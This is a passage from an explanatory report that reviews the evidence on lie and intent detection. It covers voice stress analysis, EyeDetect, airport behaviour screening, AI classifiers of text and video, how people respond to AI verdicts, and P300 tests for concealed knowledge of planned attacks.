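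Lee and colleagues then removed the part of the program's pattern that also predicted choices in the control game. The corrected program was almost as good at detecting lies, with an index of 0.560, and could now tell lies from selfish requests slightly better than chance, with an index of 0.533. This suggests that the scans contain some signal more specific to deception, but it is very weak. The correction removes only what the control game captures, and a frightened innocent suspect differs from a truthful player in other ways. Real liars also make up their own lies instead of choosing between two prepared messages.

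Setionago (2026), in *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie*, reports on a study in which sensors detected a distinct mental effort in people who were about to lie. Before this could be used on a suspect, researchers would have to show that the signal doesn't also appear when an honest person prepares to answer a difficult question. Detecting that someone is about to lie is also very different from detecting that they are planning a crime.

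### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress programs look for tiny tremors in speech that, according to their makers, come from the stress of trying to deceive. They need no sensors on the body and can analyse recordings and telephone calls. By 2008 one manufacturer said that more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used its product.

Some experiments had found that stress changes the voice, but it was unclear whether voice analysis programs could detect lies. Their supporters argued that laboratory tests were unfair because volunteers with nothing to lose don't feel enough stress. Damphousse's *Voice Stress Analysis* describes a study designed to meet this objection. Researchers asked 319 men who had been in the Oklahoma County jail for less than a day whether they had recently used any of five illegal drugs. Each man then gave a urine sample, which the researchers used to check his answers.

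The study covered two programs, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) and the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA):

| | LVA | CVSA | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies flagged as deceptive | 21% | 8% | 15% |
| Truthful answers flagged as deceptive | 5% | 10% | 8.5% |

CVSA flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. LVA seems to have done better, but only about 14% of the men lied, or roughly 45 people divided between the two programs, so its advantage could come from a handful of men. Damphousse put the programs' average accuracy at about 50%, weighing both missed lies and false alarms.

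People also disagreed about what the programs' output meant. According to the study's full report, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis*, expert and novice readings correlated at only 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

The programs may still have made people more honest. In an earlier survey at the same jail, without voice analysis, 40% had lied about recent drug use, compared with 14% in this study. Both groups of men knew they would have to give a urine sample, but interviewers told only the second group that a computer would detect lies. The groups were different and the earlier interview was longer, so the programs may not explain the whole gap. If they do, it is because people believed in them. The National Research Council similarly found no evidence that a polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that people believe is real.

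A bluff like this will probably work less well as people learn how inaccurate the programs are, and Damphousse mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used them. Police have nevertheless remained interested, as Walker describes in *A Guilty Voice* (2025).

### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, which the Utah company Converus launched in 2014, relies on signs of mental effort instead of stress. A person reads statements on a computer and marks them true or false while a camera records their eyes. In the case of the missing vial, one statement might be "I took the vial from the freezer." The company's president says in Utah Business' *Move over, polygraph* that the extra effort of lying widens the pupils by up to a tenth of a millimetre. In the underlying research, *Lyin’ Eyes*, Cook, Hacker and colleagues also measured how people read the statements.

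The effect on the pupils is plausible, but pupils also widen when an honest person has to think hard. A worker who once moved the vial to another shelf may have to think about whether that counts as taking it, while a thief who has rehearsed the denial may not need to think.

Converus cites studies with about 85% accuracy and samples of up to 150 people. Much of this evidence comes from researchers with a stake in the product. In *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (2016), John Kircher and David Raskin of the University of Utah disclose financial interests in Converus. Kircher also co-wrote *Lyin' Eyes*.

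This makes testing by other laboratories more important, though it doesn't make their results wrong. In MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), Charles Honts, who was on Converus's advisory board, called the system interesting but did not use it, because the database was fairly small and came mostly from one laboratory. Converus's president said that the company had trained its algorithm on hundreds of thousands of interviews. That number is reassuring only if the company knows from independent evidence who lied in them.

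Other laboratories have found that pupils widen during lies. This supports the theory behind EyeDetect, but it doesn't test whether EyeDetect's questions, scoring and thresholds work on new people. The eye-tracking experiments in Krakow and Belgrade didn't test this either, because they examined recognition of crime details.

Even if the 85% figure is right for both liars and truthful people, EyeDetect wouldn't be suitable for finding spies. In the imaginary agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, it would catch 8 or 9 spies and flag about 1,500 loyal employees.

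### Watching passengers at airports

In its 2007 fiscal year, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying officers at airports to spot passengers who intended to do harm. By 2012 the programme, known as SPOT, had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes how officers in the programme watched the queue in pairs, usually for less than 30 seconds per passenger. They looked for clusters of 94 signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for those they saw. A passenger with enough points had to go through a search and a casual conversation, which took about 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger gained more points or if they found something such as a forged document.

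The theory was that people planning an attack would be afraid of discovery and would show it. The auditors found little support for this in reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people judging behaviour did no better than guessing, or only slightly better. In one of those reviews, people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. The auditors also cited a 2008 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness can be used to infer a person's future behaviour or intent.

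The TSA's main evidence for SPOT was a 2011 study comparing passengers officers chose for their behaviour with passengers chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of "high-risk". The definitions covered forged documents, prohibited or illegal items, and arrests, but did not require any connection with a planned attack.

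The comparison was also unfair. Suppose a passenger needs 5 points for a search and 8 for a referral to the police. Someone chosen for suspicious behaviour starts the search with at least 5 points and needs at most 3 more, while someone chosen at random may start with none and need all 8. The first passenger is more likely to be referred to the police, and so more likely to be arrested, even if the two are equally guilty.

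The officers also knew which passengers were supposed to be random selections, and may have searched them less carefully. Some officers didn't choose these passengers randomly. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that place in the queue.

The programme mostly found other offences or nothing. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for a search and then referred 8,700 of them to the police. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of those referred for a search, for reasons such as outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and immigration offences. Skift, citing the same auditors, reports that none of the 1,083 arrests in the programme's first four and a half years was on terrorism charges.

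These figures don't prove that the officers would have missed a terrorist, since there may have been none among the some 1.3 billion people who passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports in those two years. With few or no attackers, nobody could calculate the programme's sensitivity. TSA officials said that other agencies had followed up 50 to 60 referrals for possible links to terrorism, but had rarely if ever told the TSA what they found.

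The officers' referral rates varied widely, from none to 26 in the equivalent of four working weeks. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors examined. Of the 25 officers they interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were open to interpretation.

Officers might also react to who passengers were instead of what they did. In a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, security officials questioned passengers selected for their behaviour more often than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical characteristics. They concluded that profiling explained the result better than behaviour did.

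The Department of Homeland Security rejected the auditors' recommendation to limit the programme's funding and called their analysis of the 2011 study misleading. That study had linked 14 of 41 signs to at least one of its outcomes, and the auditors' reanalysis linked 18. But the auditors considered the underlying records too unreliable to support either result, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger.

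The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in only three of the sources, covering eight of the signs. Most of the other sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. That year, GAO also reported that the TSA had data on how well its checkpoint screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

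The TSA abolished the separate job of behaviour detection officer in its 2017 fiscal year. Russell (2019), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that ordinary screeners with the right training could still use the method, and HSToday reports that there were 2,541 such screeners in January 2019. Another programme, Quiet Skies, had air marshals secretly watch selected passengers for signs such as sweating or twitching. When the government ended it in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security said it had cost $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attack, according to WORLD's *TSA axes Quiet Skies watchlist program*.

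### Silent Talker and iBorderCtrl

A computer could at least apply the same rules to every passenger. In the early 2000s, Janet Rothwell and colleagues at Manchester Metropolitan University built a system called Silent Talker to detect lies from video. They trained a neural network on a few dozen clips of people answering questions honestly or dishonestly. A later version measures about 40 features, such as blinking and the angle of the head, many times a second. It then looks for combinations of movements that the liars in its training data shared.

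Silent Talker's developers assume that mental effort, or pleasure in getting away with a lie, affects how people move. One of them, James O'Shea, told MIT Technology Review that they don't need a working model of how this happens, because the AI can figure it out. The psychologist Ewout Meijer replied that a computer might well detect facial movements better than people, but that detecting them doesn't show whether they mean someone is lying.

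Silent Talker's accuracy has never been much above 80% in published research. Rothwell said the early system failed completely if a person wore glasses, and that its tests used a staged theft and constant lighting. The training group in a 2018 paper had only 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no Black or Hispanic participants. Measuring each face many times a second produces a lot of data, but all of it comes from those 32 people. The company said its other experiments, some of them confidential, brought the total into the hundreds.

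The EU nevertheless funded a trial of technology derived from Silent Talker at its borders. The project, iBorderCtrl, received about €4.5 million and tested the system on volunteers in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. In 2018 the European Commission promoted it as a "success story" that would make border crossings more efficient and help prevent terrorism. After politicians and privacy groups criticised iBorderCtrl, the Commission described it as just a research project. If the system were 80% accurate for honest travellers at a real border, it would wrongly flag 2,000 out of every 10,000 of them.

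Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, sued to obtain documents about the project, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU agency responsible had withheld many of them to protect the project partners' commercial interests. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, but allowed the agency to keep information about the project's specific tools and methods secret. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Outside scientists therefore could not use the case to check how well the system had worked.

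Other attempts to automate behaviour screening have similar gaps in their evidence. The Department of Homeland Security ended one such project, Future Attribute Screening Technology, in 2011. University of Arizona researchers developed a kiosk called AVATAR, which analyses people's faces, voices and body language. They later started a company to sell a similar machine. The company claimed about 85% accuracy and advertised help in "uncovering hidden plans", but when MIT Technology Review investigated in 2020, no independent group had reproduced the results. Judee Burgoon, one of the developers, said such systems "cannot directly measure deceit".

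### What would a convincing test look like?

All these methods share the polygraph's basic weakness, which is that truthful people also experience stress, fear, mental effort and self-interest. A convincing test of any of them therefore has to include truthful people in the same state as the liars. Lee and colleagues did this for selfishness with their control game. A test of EyeDetect could include truthful people who find the statements confusing, and a test of airport screening could include honest passengers who are afraid of flying or about to miss a connection.

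Researchers also need to set the questions, scoring and threshold in advance, then test people who played no part in developing the system. Ideally, these people would come from another laboratory or country and include experienced liars. The Oklahoma jail study came closest to this, because it used products already on the market, people with a real reason to lie, and a urine test that could show who had lied.

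## Can AI detect lies from words and video?

Computer programs can detect some lies from a person's words, and they usually do better than unaided people. When half the statements in a test are lies, the programs are right about three times in four on average. But many of these tests have serious flaws, and accuracy tends to fall on new kinds of statement. Programs that analyse video have the same problems. Both kinds of program still appeal to anyone who wants to check large numbers of people, because they can judge far more statements than human experts could.

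### How a program learns to judge statements

Researchers first collect statements and label them true or false. They might ask 500 people to describe a real holiday and 500 others to invent one. Software then turns each statement into numbers. Older programs count things like words, place names and uses of "I". Many newer ones use embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings.

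A classifier, the part of the system that makes the judgement, looks for patterns in these numbers that separate the true statements from the false ones. For example, descriptions of real holidays might contain more street names. The researchers then test the classifier on descriptions it has not seen, to check that it has not just memorised its training examples.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on programs that detect lies from words, covering 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. The average accuracy across the 3,653 classifiers whose results were combined was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers did poorly when the statements were mostly true or mostly false. When 90% were of one kind, average accuracy was about 84%, while giving the more common answer every time would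 be right 90% of the time.

In most of the reports, nobody could be sure which statements were lies. Only 12% used statements that researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. In 38%, researchers told people to lie or be honest and trusted them to do it, although people mix true memories into invented stories. In another 26%, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as a court verdict or an observer's impression.

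Researchers had tested only 24% of the classifiers on a different dataset from the one used for training. Accuracy in those tests was about 4.7 percentage points lower on average, and some studies found much larger drops. In one case, a program that could detect false opinions failed to detect false statements about intentions.

More advanced AI made little difference. Compared with simple statistical classifiers, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) scored 1.2 points lower, and smaller language models scored 3.5 points higher. The smaller models may have done better because researchers usually trained them on examples of lies, but only gave the large ones a statement and asked for a verdict. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it can't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

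### When a program learns the wrong thing

A classifier uses any pattern that separates true statements from false ones, even if it has nothing to do with lying. About a quarter of the reports used the same collection of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and people hired through an odd-jobs website wrote the fake ones. A program could do well on this collection just by recognising how each group writes.

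Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much such differences matter. They asked smartphone owners to review their phones, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Other people wrote fake reviews of phones they didn't own, and the researchers collected real reviews of the same or similar phones from Amazon. They then trained classifiers on different combinations:

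| How the true and false reviews differed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and whether the writer owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and where the review came from | 84–87% |
| All three | 88% |

Most of the program's advantage over guessing came from the other two differences, so a researcher who saw only the last row might overestimate how well it detected lies.

Results from large language models vary in a similar way. When Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the hotel reviews, it classified 92% of them correctly. It got only 58% right when trained on transcripts of laboratory recordings of people lying about whom they liked.

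### Video and voice

Programs that analyse video, including the one tested in the iBorderCtrl project, learn from labelled examples in much the same way. They measure things such as facial movements, gaze direction and voice pitch.

Much of the research relies on 121 clips from real trials, which *Can lies be faked?* (2022) describes as the only public video dataset of high-stakes lies its researchers knew of. Its labels depend largely on verdicts, so a jury's mistake can turn an honest statement into a "lie". Some programs have reached 99% accuracy on these clips, but Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, found a large difference between the sexes:

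| Speaker | Lies | Truths | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 |

Assuming that every woman is lying and every man is honest would give the right answer for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. Mambreyan trained programs to guess a speaker's sex from facial expressions, then applied this rule to the guesses. This method was right about who was lying 60–65% of the time, compared with 72–78% for programs trained to detect lies. *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, by Mambreyan and Punskaya, reports that leading techniques did no better than chance on a dataset without this sex bias.

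The clips also come from only 56 people, so a program may learn to recognise the speaker or even the courtroom instead of signs of lying. The neural network trained on polygraph charts has the same risk.

Two recent competitions tested whether programs could detect lies in unfamiliar recordings. In the first, described in *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), teams trained their programs on the courtroom clips and two laboratory datasets. The best of 21 teams reached 62.4% accuracy on the final test.

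The following year's winner reached 71.4% (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *SVC 2026*). Its program turned measurements of the face into written descriptions, which a large language model then analysed. The teams in second and third place reached only about 57%. They also scored very low on a measure that penalises programs for failing to recognise one of the two categories, which suggests that their programs gave nearly every clip the same label. The winner's result is encouraging, but the training and test data had changed since 2025, so comparing the two competitions' results is not a reliable way to measure progress.

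In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to examine a speaker's words, face and voice in turn and then look for conflicts between them, such as a cheerful account in a strained voice. Its accuracy was 76.8% and 77.6% on the two datasets used for its main training, and 71.2% and 69.4% on two others. General-purpose models that accept video, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged between 47% and 53% across the four datasets, but stronger models have since replaced them.

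A drop of about seven points is smaller than the drop for many earlier programs. However, the 71.2% comes from the courtroom clips, on which the rule about men and women would get 68%. The 69.4% comes from a television game in which 862 of 1,049 statements are lies. If the test used the whole collection, answering "lie" every time would have scored 82%. Song and colleagues say they kept both datasets for testing, but they also list both as sources for the larger dataset from which they drew the model's first training examples, so it is unclear how new the recordings were to the model.

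General-purpose models may also miss what happens in a video. In an example from Miah and colleagues, a model output "minimal hand gestures" for a clip in which human observers had recorded complex hand movements. Some of these models process only a couple of frames per second, which is too few to catch a brief expression.

### Better questions instead of better software

Unlike a program reading a finished statement, an interviewer can ask questions that make lying harder. Suppose the laboratory worker suspected of taking the vial claims to have spent the evening in the canteen.

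The interviewer could ask for more detail. According to a theory called reality monitoring, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones. The related verifiability approach counts only details that someone could check, such as the name of a colleague at the next table. Liars tend to avoid such details because checking them could expose the lie.

The interviewer could also make the story harder to tell, perhaps by asking the worker to tell it in reverse order or to sketch the room. A liar who rehearsed the story may not have prepared for this.

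Another method uses evidence the worker doesn't know about. If a door log shows the worker entered the freezer room at 8 p.m., the interviewer first asks for a full account of the evening without mentioning the log. An innocent worker will probably mention the visit, while a guilty one may leave it out and so contradict the log. Other people can check this contradiction, unlike nervousness or vague wording, though it may still have an innocent explanation, such as a borrowed key card.

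The review by Loconte and colleagues brings together average results from several lines of research:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Computer counts of single language cues | 55% |
| Counting verifiable details | 60% |
| Scoring statements by hand for many signs of real memory | 70% |
| Standard interviews | 56% |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| Automated classifiers | 74% |

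The rows come from different studies, so the small differences near the top mean little. Researchers often developed the manual methods on small samples and tested them on the same statements, which exaggerates accuracy.

Interviewers can combine well-chosen questions with software that analyzes the answers. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of interviews that included unexpected questions. Working from the transcripts, untrained people distinguished lies from truths with 55% accuracy and experts with 59%. Classifiers reached 69% using cues from psychological theory and 77% using patterns they found in the data.

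All these methods can be unfair to honest people who speak differently. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research showing that people often give simpler and less detailed accounts in a second language, even when honest. Liars in some cultures use "I" less than honest people do, while in others they use it more. A program can also rely too heavily on detail. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1 had given detail, or the lack of it, as a reason for its verdict. The model called all 67 vague reviews fake and was wrong about 13. It called the 19 detailed ones genuine, but 7 were fake.

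### Is there a ceiling at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling of 70–75% accuracy, because very different methods have ended up in that range. That range describes past results reasonably well, but an average doesn't prove that a limit exists. The similar figures could also come from errors that happen to balance out.

Wrong labels can make a detector seem less accurate than it is. If a program correctly classifies 80% of statements, but researchers have mislabeled 10% of them at random, the program will appear to be right about 74% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). Errors can also inflate accuracy. As the smartphone experiment shows, a program that is 60–70% accurate can appear to reach nearly 90%. The average of 74.4% includes studies with both kinds of error.

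The cues are also weak. In the research on single language cues, lies and truths differed by an average of only 0.26 standard deviations. Reaching 75% accuracy requires a difference of about 1.35, assuming scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width. A program would need about 27 cues of average strength to reach that difference, each providing entirely new information. But real cues overlap, since someone who gives few details also tends to mention few places and times.

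Velutharambath and colleagues tried to separate lying from other differences between texts. They asked people to argue for a statement and recorded whether the writers believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth would be lying if they argued that the Earth goes round the Sun. Because writing an argument can change a person's mind, in later versions of the experiment the researchers asked people about their beliefs before and after they wrote.

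The usual language cues were almost unrelated to lying in these arguments, in both German and English. Classifiers that did well on other datasets did little better than chance on these, and large language models classified most of the arguments as honest, partly because they treated correctness as sincerity. In the other datasets the researchers examined, some cues were weakly related to lying, but the useful cues differed between datasets.

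This was an unusually hard test. People arguing about a general fact have no memory of an event to describe or hide, so the experiment can't rule out detectable signs in invented alibis. The smartphone reviews suggest that some signal remains when researchers control for other differences. Even so, weak and inconsistent cues appear to be a bigger obstacle than poor data. In the review, accuracy was about six points lower in studies with verifiable labels than in those that trusted people to lie when told to, so better data might well lower average accuracy.

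A stronger model, trained on many kinds of lies in many languages, might still find patterns that current programs miss, and Loconte and colleagues recommend building one. But if an honest worker and a thief both write "I was in the canteen all evening", no model can tell from the words alone which of them is lying.

### How people respond to an AI's verdict

A lie detector's effect also depends on how people use its results. To study this, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart (*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2024). The model was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the honest statements as lies.

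Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each and earned a bonus for a correct judgement. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

| What the judges saw | Share who accused the writer |
|---|---:|
| No AI verdict | 19% |
| AI verdict shown to everyone | 30% |
| AI verdict bought for 5p | 58% |

When the AI called a statement a lie, 40% of people who were shown the verdict without having to request it made an accusation, compared with 85% of those who had paid to see it. Only about a third of people paid when they had the option. Those who did don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with. In a separate group, people could request the verdict but never received it. Those who requested it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

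This willingness to accuse would do more harm where lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the program would flag about 81 of the lies and 424 of the 900 honest statements. People who followed 85% of its flags would wrongly accuse about 360 honest writers.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that the judges did not know how accurate the program was. In the 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, 373 people knew the accuracy of a fictitious AI, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They saw its ratings before rating statements themselves on a scale from false to true. People relied more on the better AI, but their ratings were still less accurate than its own, with an accuracy index of 0.76 compared with 0.90.

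They also moved further from the AI's rating when it was more confident, especially when it rated a statement as a lie. Part of this may be arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and stays near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme rating than from a moderate one. But that doesn't explain why people resisted confident ratings of lying more than confident ratings of honesty. A reluctance to call someone a liar probably contributed.

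Adding a human reviewer is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Reviewers may reject correct accusations from an accurate program, and people who ask for a program's verdict may believe its false accusations even when the program is poor.

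## Can any method detect an intention to act?

Nobody has shown that any method can reliably identify people who intend to do harm. Researchers have had some success with related problems. Certain interview questions help separate cover stories from real plans, and brain-wave recordings can show that a person knows about a planned attack. But a person may know about an attack without wanting to carry it out, and even someone who honestly denies planning one may start later.

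### How an intention differs from a past act

An intention is the state of mind that comes before a person's own action. It usually involves commitment and often some planning, unlike a wish. Granhag (2010), in *On the Psycho-Legal Study of True and False Intentions*, distinguishes three tasks. An interviewer may judge whether a traveller is lying about a stated plan, try to infer a plan the traveller hasn't stated, or look for the one person in a crowd who is about to carry out a known plot. Most of the research concerns stated plans. A lie about a stated plan doesn't necessarily mean that the traveller is dangerous, since someone who claims to be flying to a conference may be hiding a visit to a lover.

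A plan can also be conditional. A laboratory worker who has taken a vial might sell it if someone offered a million dollars, but nobody has. If an examiner asks "Do you intend to sell it?", it isn't clear whether "no" is a lie.

People can also mislead others without lying. *Detecting false intent using eye blink measures* quotes a widely used definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker considers untrue. A worker who has convinced himself that he will return the vial next week doesn't meet that definition, so a perfect lie detector would pass him even if everyone who knows him expects him to sell the vial.

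A person's later conduct doesn't reliably show whether they lied about their intentions. Granhag points out that a person who announces one plan and then does something else may have lied or changed their mind. Even a person who does what they denied planning may have decided to do it after the interview.

Wrong judgements about intentions can be disastrous. In 2008 police in Kauhajoki, Finland, questioned a student, Matti Saari, about his new gun licence and the videos he had posted of himself shooting. The officer in charge accepted his account of his plans. The next morning Saari killed ten people at his college. At a CIA base in Afghanistan, staff didn't strip-search an informant called al-Balawi because they believed he had come to share intelligence. He killed eight people with a suicide bomb. People also dismiss true accounts. In 1996 a Sudanese informant told American investigators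 about al-Qaeda's plans, and hardly anyone in the United States paid attention.

Granhag also describes a case that didn't depend on judging anyone's sincerity. In 2006 a group in Britain planned to blow up airliners with bombs disguised as soft drinks. The three main suspects denied throughout their trial that airliners were the target. But months of surveillance had produced evidence of their preparations, and the court convicted them of conspiracy to murder.

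### Interviews about a shopping trip

To study lies about the future, researchers give people a plan, let them believe they will carry it out, and stop them just before they do. In *True and false intentions*, Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013) gave 70 students in Gothenburg ten minutes to plan an errand in the city's main shopping mall. Half planned to buy two gifts. The others planned to leave a memory stick of supposedly illegal material on a shop shelf, and prepared a cover story about going shopping. All expected to set off for the mall. When they went to collect a tram ticket, the researchers stopped them and told them to imagine that mall security had picked them out for questioning.

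The interviewers, who didn't know who was lying, first asked each student what they were going to do, including which shop they would visit first. Liars and truth-tellers gave equally long and detailed answers. The interviewers then asked how the students had planned the trip, including which part had been hardest to plan. The truth-tellers' answers to these questions were longer, and seemed clearer and more detailed. They could remember planning to buy gifts, while the liars had prepared a story about the trip but not about planning it.

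The method replaces a question about the future with one about the recent past, which people can remember. But the liars had to plan both a crime and a cover story in the same ten minutes that the truth tellers had to plan only a shopping trip, which may explain part of the difference. A more careful plotter could also plan a real shopping trip as well as the crime, and then answer every question about the trip truthfully.

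The experiment also suits only a narrow kind of intention. Granhag limits this research to single acts that a person has already decided to carry out very soon, at a known time and place. A laboratory worker with a grudge but no definite plan would have little to remember.

### What travellers say about their plans

At a British airport, Vrij and colleagues asked passengers about their trips. Some had agreed to lie about the purpose but not the destination. The liars' accounts were as detailed as those of honest passengers but less plausible. Sooniste and colleagues report that a later study, in which soldiers and police officers acted as undercover agents, had the same result. Plausibility is a risky cue, however, because some honest people have odd reasons for travelling.

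In *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012), Warmelink and colleagues asked truth-tellers and liars about the basic facts, main events, transport and planning of an upcoming trip. One of the researchers explains in *The Psychologist* that truth-tellers gave more detail than liars only when the questions were unexpected. When the questions were expected, liars could even give more detail than truth-tellers, presumably because they had prepared.

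Other findings about detail have not held up. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes an experiment in which true travel plans contained more details of time and place than false ones. The difference disappeared in a second, more realistic experiment and in a direct repeat of the first. When another team asked people about their weekend plans, the liars mentioned more places and people than the truth-tellers.

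In *An Investigation on the Detectability of Deceptive Intent about Flying*, Kleinberg, Nahari and colleagues told some of their 222 participants to be as specific as possible about their travel plans, to try to bring out a difference between liars and truth-tellers. The instruction made both groups' answers more specific but didn't help to tell the groups apart.

Methods designed for past events do not always work on plans. Asking for a story in reverse order is supposed to expose liars because they find it harder. Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, using people who had planned a task and were about to start it. Observers who watched the interviews were more likely to mistake truth-tellers for liars when the interviewer used reverse order. The truth-tellers looked as though they were thinking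 hard, and they probably were, since they had no completed event to recount in reverse.

Looking for detail in plans may have a general weakness. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* cites research showing that people picture past events in more detail than future ones, so an honest account of the future may already be vague. Knieps, Granhag and Vrij (2014) also note in *Been there before?* that people imagine a future visit more specifically if they know the place. An honest tourist on a first trip to London could easily sound vaguer than a liar who used to live there.

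No meta-analysis seems to cover only lies about intentions. Granhag and Mac Giolla's review, *Preventing future crimes*, groups the studies by approach and does not estimate an overall accuracy. One of the few clear accuracy figures comes from von Schenk and colleagues, who trained a language model on statements about weekend plans. It was right 67% of the time when half the statements were lies, which is better than guessing but far below the accuracy an airport would need.

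### Better questions at the airport

The most impressive result comes from a trial at Heathrow and several other airports. The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando recruited 204 people to pose as passengers, with false identities and boarding passes. According to The Conversation's *Airport security measures aren't good enough*, each was paid £60 and promised another £60 for getting through security. The recruits mixed with real travellers, so officers had to find a few liars in a large crowd.

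Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* reports that 79 officers who had learned a conversational method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement caught 66% of the mock passengers, while 83 officers who looked for suspicious signs caught 3%.

This is good evidence that asking questions works better than watching for nerves, but weaker evidence that questions can reveal intent. Ormerod describes the method as testing what passengers say about themselves, and the mock passengers were lying about who they were. For example, an officer can ask someone who claims to have studied in Leeds how they got to lectures. But an attacker travelling under their own name, with a real job and a real ticket, could answer such questions honestly and lie only about what they meant to do on the plane.

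### Knowing about a planned attack

An examiner who already suspects a particular plot could test whether a suspect knows about it. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011) tried this in *A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test*, using the P300, a brain response to something rare and meaningful. Twelve students read a briefing that cast them as terrorists preparing an attack on Houston in July. It described the advantages and drawbacks of four kinds of bomb, four targets in the city and four dates. The students chose one bomb, one target and one date, and explained their choices in a letter to their supposed superior. Twelve other students planned a holiday instead.

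Everyone then watched the names of six cities, six months and six types of attack appear on a screen while electrodes recorded their brain waves. The researchers compared the responses to "Houston", "July" and "bomb" with those to the other words. They identified all 12 mock terrorists and flagged none of the holidaymakers.

The researchers also analysed the results as if they didn't know the right answers, assuming that the word that drew the largest response was the true one. This identified 10 of the 12 mock terrorists and picked out 20 of the 30 details those ten knew. There were still no false alarms.

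These results come from a small group. If the test's real false positive rate were 20%, there would be about a 7% chance of no false alarms among 12 innocent people. The researchers chose the threshold for the second analysis because it separated these people best. They also excluded three students for whom July or Houston had a personal meaning, which investigators couldn't do with a suspect who grew up in Houston. The researchers suggest that asking about more details would compensate for this.

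A newer experiment had more mixed results. In *P300‐Based Memory Detection Applied to a Mock Terrorism Scenario* (2026), 41 students acted as either mock terrorists or innocent controls. The test used pictures of an accomplice, the crime scene and a fake bomb. The accuracy index ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, depending on the picture. An earlier version by Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues (2024) gives a combined index of 0.79 for mock terrorists who didn't try to beat the test. Those who tried to suppress their memories were easier to detect, with an index of 0.90.

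Even a perfect version of the test would detect only knowledge. Meixner and Rosenfeld's mock terrorists were students earning course credit, and none of them intended to bomb Houston. Their brains responded to "Houston" because they had spent half an hour reading and writing about it. The test also didn't cover the decisions they had made, since "Houston", "July" and "bomb" were in everyone's briefing, whichever target, date and type of bomb a student chose. A student who had read the briefing carefully and refused to choose anything would probably have responded in much the same way.

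An undercover officer, a frightened relative, or a former member who dropped out might know the details of a real plot and so could fail the test. A person planning a different attack could pass it.

A searching test can find the right answer only if it is on the list, and Rosenfeld told Time that investigators would need "some chatter and intel to know what you are looking for". Meixner and Rosenfeld suggest starting with large regions and narrowing the search in stages, but an error at any stage would lead the examiner to the wrong place. If each stage were right 80% of the time, a four-stage search would find the right answer only 41% of the time.

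Such a test could still help investigators. If they had intercepted a message about Houston and had five suspects, a strong response from one would be a reason to look at that person first. They would then need other evidence, such as purchases or messages, to find out what the person meant to do.

### The search for "malintent"

The US Department of Homeland Security hoped to detect "malintent", its term for the intention to cause harm, without knowing anything about the plot. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) project used sensors to measure people's heart rate, gaze and other signs from a distance as they walked past.

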